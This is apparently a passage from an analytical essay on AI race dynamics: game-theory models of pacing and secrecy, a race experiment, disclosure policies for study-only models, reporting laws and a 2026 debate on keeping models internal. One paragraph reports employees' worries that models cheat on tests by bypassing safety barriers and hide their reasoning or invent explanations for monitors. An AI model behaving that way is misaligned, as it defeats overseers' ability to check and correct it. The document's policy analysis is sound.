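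The critical lag depends heavily on the hazard. If the hazard were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the critical lag would fall to about 0.20, and if it were 1 or more, firms could sustain pacing however long the lag. Firms that consider disaster less likely therefore need to see each other's work sooner to sustain pacing.

A unit of time in the model is the time a firm racing at full speed takes to add one unit of capability, and the model does not fix its length in months. The discount rate and hazard are both rates per unit of time. If firms discounted future profits at 10% a year, a discount rate of 3 per unit would make each unit last 30 years, the critical lag about 18 years and the hazard 3% a year. At a discount rate of 60% a year, a unit would last five years, the critical lag would be about three years and the hazard would be 18% a year. The example shows how secrecy can undermine pacing, but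 a laboratory can't use it to work out how many months of secrecy are too many.

### What happens before deployment

The model can't directly represent an announcement without a release, because a rival in the model sees a new capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to earn money and create risk.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that revealing internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR, would make pacing easier to sustain. This follows from their model, because a rival that sees a breakaway sooner can respond sooner. But their model leaves out that an announcement may also attract investors before the AI system has any customers, which would add to the reward for racing.

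The assumption about risk is also questionable. Unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, so a model can do harm before its developer deploys it. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes instead that the hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it. In that paper, the two firms can only race or stop for good, and the hazard ends once both have stopped.

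If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by the point where the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit. If each learns that the other has stopped only after a long enough delay, racing forever can become an equilibrium, and disaster is then eventually certain. A firm that stopped first would fall behind while its rival, unaware, kept going and adding to the danger.

The outcome depends on trust as well as speed if each firm suspects the other may be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's stop can wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. An early stop by both firms becomes possible again only when detection is faster still.

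In this model, learning that a rival has stopped would reduce risk, but an announcement of a new capability shows that the rival was still going.

### An experiment with a visible rival

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a simple race when they can see their rival's position. The 338 participants played online in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the opponent did.

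The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who went further won a prize, and players who tied split it. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the task. For someone who always chose Unsafe, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. In the 60% treatment, a winner who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds faced a 30% chance.

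The predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players chose Unsafe about equally often in the 60% and 90% treatments, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. (The researchers added the 10% treatment later.)

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The most reliable predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous choice. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002).

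Position had a weaker effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe, and each step ahead with about 26% lower odds (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048). When the analysis left out players' first-round choices, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.113).

The pattern also seems to reverse in some situations. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being further ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play, because a second coefficient of 0.466 outweighs the first. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence. A result as marginal as *p* = 0.048 could easily be chance, and the finding is exploratory, since the researchers examined position only after their planned tests had failed. They warn that their figures show associations, not causes.

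The experiment can't show whether visibility makes races more dangerous, because it had no comparison group of players who couldn't see their opponent's progress. Players also couldn't drop out, so it doesn't show whether a large gap discourages players who are behind. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. If the result about opponents' choices carries over to companies, news that a rival has shortened its safety tests might do more harm than news that the rival has a higher score.

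### One choice or repeated responses

The models' results differ mainly because the models let developers do different things with what they learn. In *Racing to the precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once. A team that learns that its rival is close can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. It can't offer to slow down if the rival does, or threaten to speed up if it doesn't.

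In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching and responding to each other. A firm can pace itself because it knows it will notice if its rival stops doing so, and the rival paces itself because it knows this too. If firms hide their positions, the threat of a response becomes less believable and the race becomes more dangerous.

Repetition doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Emery-Xu and colleagues also have states choose only once, yet find that disclosure often reduces risk. In their model, luck weakens the temptation to cut corners in a near tie. The models also differ in what developers learn about a rival. They learn how capable it is in the single-choice models, while in Fudenberg and Koh's they can also learn whether it has been keeping to an agreed speed. A rival can infer a good deal about a developer's capability from a benchmark score, but little about its speed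 unless the developer publishes scores regularly and says when it trained each model.

Despite the calls for pacing in 2026, developers have not agreed on a common limit. Until they do, a laboratory that learns that a rival is close will probably use the news to decide how much testing to do before its next launch. That decision is nearer to the choice in *Racing to the precipice* than to the repeated models, which show what visibility can do for firms that are trying to pace. The repeated models seem closer to laboratories' situation in one respect, since laboratories release AI models every few weeks and can respond to each other.

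Sharing the research itself could have a different effect from revealing who is ahead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan assumes, based on a scenario, that three racing laboratories would take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calculates that they would take 69 months under a common rule. They would slow to the same pace without the rule if every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. None could get ahead, and each would bear all the extra danger its research created, because its findings would advance all the others.

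Gan notes that real releases fall short of this, since laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. An announcement that gives a score but no method falls much further short, because it reveals the size of the developer's lead without reducing it.

Voluntary announcements are also a poor substitute for monitoring. A firm that had promised to pace its development but was secretly racing would have no reason to announce a model that revealed this. An evaluator inside the company could report the breach, provided the company could not prevent publication. Without such an evaluator, the rival would have to guess why the firm was silent, and it might guess wrong, as OpenAI did when it took a two-word post to mean that a Millennium problem had been solved.

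## Whether a developer that only studies its models can avoid race effects

A developer that trains a powerful model only to study it takes no customers from its rivals. If released products drive the race, its work should give them almost no reason to hurry. If news of a capability is enough to speed them up, the effect depends on what the developer discloses and to whom. It could disclose nothing, publish only the knowledge it gains from the model, publish what the model can do, or report confidentially to a government or an outside evaluator.

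To compare these policies, imagine a laboratory that trains a large model on biological data. It scores far above any public model. The researchers examine its internals and find a previously unknown weakness in a drug-resistant bacterium.

### Four policies compared

If the laboratory stays silent, rivals learn nothing about feasibility or method for as long as the secret holds. They can only guess at the laboratory's position, and they may guess too high. Silence also prevents others from developing a drug from the discovery, and governments from learning that models have become this good at biology.

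If the laboratory publishes only the weakness, other scientists can confirm it by experiment and start work on a drug. How much rivals learn about the model depends on how surprising the finding is. They can learn little about the method from the biology, but readers will want to know how the laboratory found the weakness. If it refuses to explain, scientists could protest, as they did when AlphaFold 3 was published without its code.

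Publishing the model's scores shows rivals that such performance is feasible and how far behind they are. It probably also attracts the most money, for the laboratory and for anyone who promises to match its results. Scores alone reveal little about the laboratory's methods, unlike a full technical paper.

A confidential report keeps this information from rival laboratories unless it leaks. But governments also compete with each other. AlphaGo probably helped make AI a higher priority for China, and an official who reads that a domestic laboratory has an impressive model might decide to fund more. Evaluators have no budget for funding models, so reporting only to them should carry less of this risk.

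The table gives the likely result for each channel. The entries are judgements drawn from past cases, not measurements.

| Policy | Feasibility | Method | Resources | Perceived position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete silence | Nothing until a leak | Nothing until a leak or a departure | Little public effect; investors may want private evidence | Rivals guess |
| Knowledge only | Little from modest findings, a lot from striking ones | Little, unless readers demand an explanation | Some prestige and money | Rivals get a rough idea |
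| Capabilities | A lot | Little from scores, a lot from a full paper | Probably the largest effect | Rivals get the clearest view |
| Confidential reports | Nothing for rivals until a leak | Nothing for rivals until a leak | A government may spend more | Officials can compare developers; rivals can't |

Confidential reporting looks like the best option if the recipients keep the secret, because it has most of the advantages of silence and still lets someone outside the company prepare. It does little for the public, who would have to trust the people reading the reports.

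Under any of these policies, rivals that know of the model can't be sure the developer will never sell it, because the developer could change its plans. Anthropic, for example, kept the first Claude for safety research in 2022 and launched it the next year. A cautious rival might therefore treat a study-only model as a product that will be released later.

### How long silence lasts

Claude Mythos Preview stayed secret for about a month after Anthropic's staff began using it. On 26 March 2026, Nolan (2026) revealed in the Fortune article *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company had left a draft announcement publicly accessible. Anthropic's blog software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. Close to 3,000 unpublished files were searchable, including details of a private retreat for chief executives. Two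 security researchers had found the material separately. Anthropic closed access after Fortune contacted it, and blamed "human error".

The draft said that Anthropic had finished training Mythos, and that the model was larger than the company's Opus models, expensive to run, and far ahead of any other model in cybersecurity. Rivals therefore learned that such a model was feasible and where Anthropic stood, and the mention of its size gave them a hint about method. Anthropic then confirmed to Fortune that the model was a "step change", which turned the leak into an announcement 12 days before the planned one.

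A secret has its full effect only if it lasts until rivals reach the same point by themselves. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Logan Graham of Anthropic expected other companies to release similar models in 6 to 18 months. By that estimate, one month of secrecy was far too short. But Anthropic was preparing to publicise Mythos, and a developer that intended to stay silent would have had no draft announcement that could leak.

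Silence can also reveal information. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms can split spontaneously, was serving in the army when he looked through foreign journals for work on nuclear fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. He concluded that these countries must be working on a bomb in secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

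The missing papers seem to have had some influence on the Soviets. Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet bomb project, recalled that the lack of any American response to Flerov's discovery was "one of the foundations which convinced the Soviets". The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books quotes his remark from a book by the American physicist Herbert York.

However, Soviet leaders had better evidence. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet spies revealed the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that their reports made the Kremlin more interested in its own scientists. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says that the army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, as intelligence confirmed the Western work. The Soviet Union would therefore probably have started its programme without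 Flerov's letter.

What Flerov detected was an effort, not a success. The Americans did not have a working reactor when he wrote, let alone a bomb.

Flerov noticed the silence because physicists had been publishing freely until then. An AI laboratory that stops publishing on one line of research may give a similar clue, though one that has never published would not. Frontier developers already say little about their training methods, so a gap in the literature would be harder to spot today. But competitors can still watch them order chips, rent data centres and hire specialists.

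Staff who leave can also take secrets with them. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* describes researchers leaving large companies to found their own laboratories. A researcher who takes no documents can still remember which approach worked. California, where many of the leading laboratories are based, doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

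A secret is much more likely to leak when more employees know it. Suppose each employee who knows the secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. With *n* such employees, the chance of a leak that year is 1 − 0.99*ⁿ*, which is about 18% for 20 people, 40% for 50 and almost 100% for 1,000. The 1% is invented, but the calculation illustrates why a small laboratory could keep a secret for years when a large company would probably leak it within months.

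### Raising money without a product

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024, is the best-known test of whether investors will fund research they can't see. SSI plans to sell a safe superintelligence eventually, so it isn't a study-only developer, but for its first two years it had no product and published no capabilities.

SSI was unusually secretive. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that SSI had about 20 employees in 2025 and discouraged them from mentioning the company on LinkedIn. Job candidates had to put their phones in a signal-blocking container before entering the offices. Sutskever told associates only that he had found a "different mountain to climb".

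Investors still gave SSI $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and its valuation had risen more than sixfold a few months later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. Even its investors had only limited insight into the research. In July 2026 NVIDIA invested a further sum, reportedly about $5 billion, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold in a year.

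Much of this probably depended on Sutskever's reputation, which few founders could match. But other new research laboratories have also raised money without products. Singh cites a count by The Economist, which found that 29 new laboratories had raised $23 billion in two years and that fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial.

SSI disclosed some information in raising the money. NVIDIA, which supplies chips to SSI's competitors, says it invested after "obtaining rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. SSI also said when announcing the deal, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). A rival would learn from this that a respected researcher thinks his new direction works, and that NVIDIA agreed after seeing the research. That is a kind of existence proof, though much weaker than a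 benchmark score.

By August investors were reportedly pressing for progress towards a product. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that one of them, Gavin Baker, had revealed that SSI intended to launch its first language model within days. In 2025 the company had said it would release nothing until it reached superintelligence. If Baker was right, that promise lasted less than two years, and an investor disclosed the planned launch before the company did.

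A laboratory that promised never to sell anything would find it harder to attract investors, who expect a return. It could rely on donations or public money, or earn money from its discoveries. The imaginary laboratory could patent a drug aimed at the bacterium's weakness, but patenting it would make the invention public.

### Knowledge that reveals the model

The results of microscope AI can reveal that a developer has a very capable model, a problem that other study-only work can avoid. Microscope AI is meant to produce useful knowledge for people to act on, and the most useful knowledge tends to be what people could not have found without such a model. Readers of the Riemann proof, for example, did not need a benchmark score to conclude that Anthropic had a strong mathematical model.

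Bayes' rule shows how strong such an inference can be. Suppose that rivals see a 10% chance that the imaginary laboratory has an exceptional model. They think a laboratory with such a model would have a 30% chance of finding the bacterium's weakness this year, and one without it a 1% chance. After the laboratory publishes the weakness, they should put the chance that it has an exceptional model at

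(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 77%

Now suppose the developer publishes a more ordinary finding, one it would have a 60% chance of making if it had the model and a 40% chance if it didn't. The same calculation gives only about a 14% probability that it has the model, so rivals learn very little.

One way for the laboratory to protect its secret is therefore to publish only findings that human scientists might plausibly have made. It would then have to withhold many of the discoveries that justified the project, and a long series of modest findings could still reveal the secret. The policy also becomes hard to defend when a withheld discovery could save lives.

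Delaying publication may be better. If rivals will have similar models in a year, the laboratory can publish the finding then, when readers will learn little new about feasibility. Patients wait a year for the drug instead of losing it. But the laboratory has to judge when rivals have caught up, which is difficult if they keep their models secret too. Another team might also publish first.

If rivals do work out that microscope AI succeeded, some might invest in tools for understanding models, which would help with safety. Others might copy only the first step, training a powerful predictor, and then turn it into an agent, because that is quicker and an agent is easier to sell.

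### What the law requires

A developer can't stay completely silent if the law makes it report on models that it uses only internally. Three sets of rules come closest to requiring such reports.

| Law | What it requires for internal use | Recipient | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; reports of critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests |
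| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Broadly as in California |
| The EU's AI Act | Notification, risk assessment and incident reports for the most powerful general-purpose models, but mainly those a developer places on the EU market | The European Commission's AI Office | Trade secrets and confidential business information |

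California's law is the clearest. It requires quarterly summaries from developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict them to staff who need to see them. These developers must also publish a general framework that covers the risks of internal use, but they may remove trade secrets from it. They do not have to describe in either document how they trained the model or list everything it can do.

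Because of the revenue limit, a laboratory that sells nothing, such as SSI in July 2026, does not have to send California a quarterly summary, however powerful its model is. It would still have to report a critical safety incident if its model had used enough computing power. New York adopted much of California's wording, including the focus on developers with large revenues.

The European rules are less certain for a model that never leaves the company. The AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Its preamble says that the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, but that models posing systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations. Where the rules apply, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning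 that it will. The Commission publishes a list of such models, subject to commercial confidentiality, so a confidential notification could lead to a small public announcement.

Outside reviewers can add to the information officials get under these laws, but they have less evidence when nobody outside the developer uses a model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, and that more evidence had appeared since the company released Claude Opus 4.6. For a study-only model, reviewers would have to get nearly all such evidence from the developer.

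### The debate of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios published Mills's report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies could safely release their best models. Some believed researchers could fix the problems, and others wanted to stop training new models. A middle option was to keep future frontier models for internal use. Another, according to Business Today, is to offer the models' abilities only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

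The employees had two main worries. One was that models trained by trial and error, with rewards for passing tests, get better at cheating as they become more capable, even if cheating means bypassing safety barriers. The other was that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or invent explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Withholding a model doesn't solve either problem, because both arise in training and internal testing.

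Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point, saying that the company's responsibility starts with training. According to Infobae, the spokesperson said that Anthropic can slow down or hold back a model, even at a cost, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Six days earlier, OpenAI had written that it holds back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time, and that it wants stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. Neither company has said that it will stop releasing models.

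The article also showed how hard it would be to keep such models secret. More than two dozen people had talked to a reporter, and what they said about the models' abilities gave every competitor information about its position. If a developer used its models only internally, worried employees would have more to disclose, and perhaps more reason to disclose it, because the public would have no other way of finding out.

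Politicians reacted at once. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act. It also reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price before the market opened that day. The fall may have had nothing to do with the article, but a listed company that stopped selling its best models would have to explain to shareholders where future growth would come from.

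### Racing without releases

Internal use could keep a race going because a model can help build its successor. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding, generating data and tasks handed to AI agents. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release the model and said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 was a noticeable improvement for internal work, but a smaller step than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

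Model 2 had no customers, but it affected how people saw the race. An analyst who calls himself ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first if other companies slowed down and it did not pause internally. A rival laboratory that agreed would have a reason to use its own best models internally too, even if neither company released another product.

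Ending releases would still remove part of the pressure. Companies pay for computing power partly with revenue from new models, and customers could no longer switch to the newest release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory makes 12 units of progress a year, and that using its best model for research doubles this to 24. It then stops releasing new models, loses revenue and has to cut its computing power by 40%. If progress falls in proportion, it makes 14.4 units a year. That is much less than the 24 it would make if it also released the model, but more than the 12 it made before the model existed.

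Rivals would also find it harder to see one another's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can be harder to sustain when rivals take longer to observe each other. A shared decision to stop releasing models might therefore reduce commercial competition but make an agreement to slow research more difficult, unless evaluators inside each company could report how fast its research was moving.

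A study-only developer avoids this problem only if it keeps the model, and what it learns from the model, out of its own work on more capable AI. An evaluator could check this fairly well by looking at who uses the model and for what. The laboratory studying bacteria would pass easily, but one studying how its model learns would find it much harder, because the same findings could make the current model safer and the next one cheaper to train.
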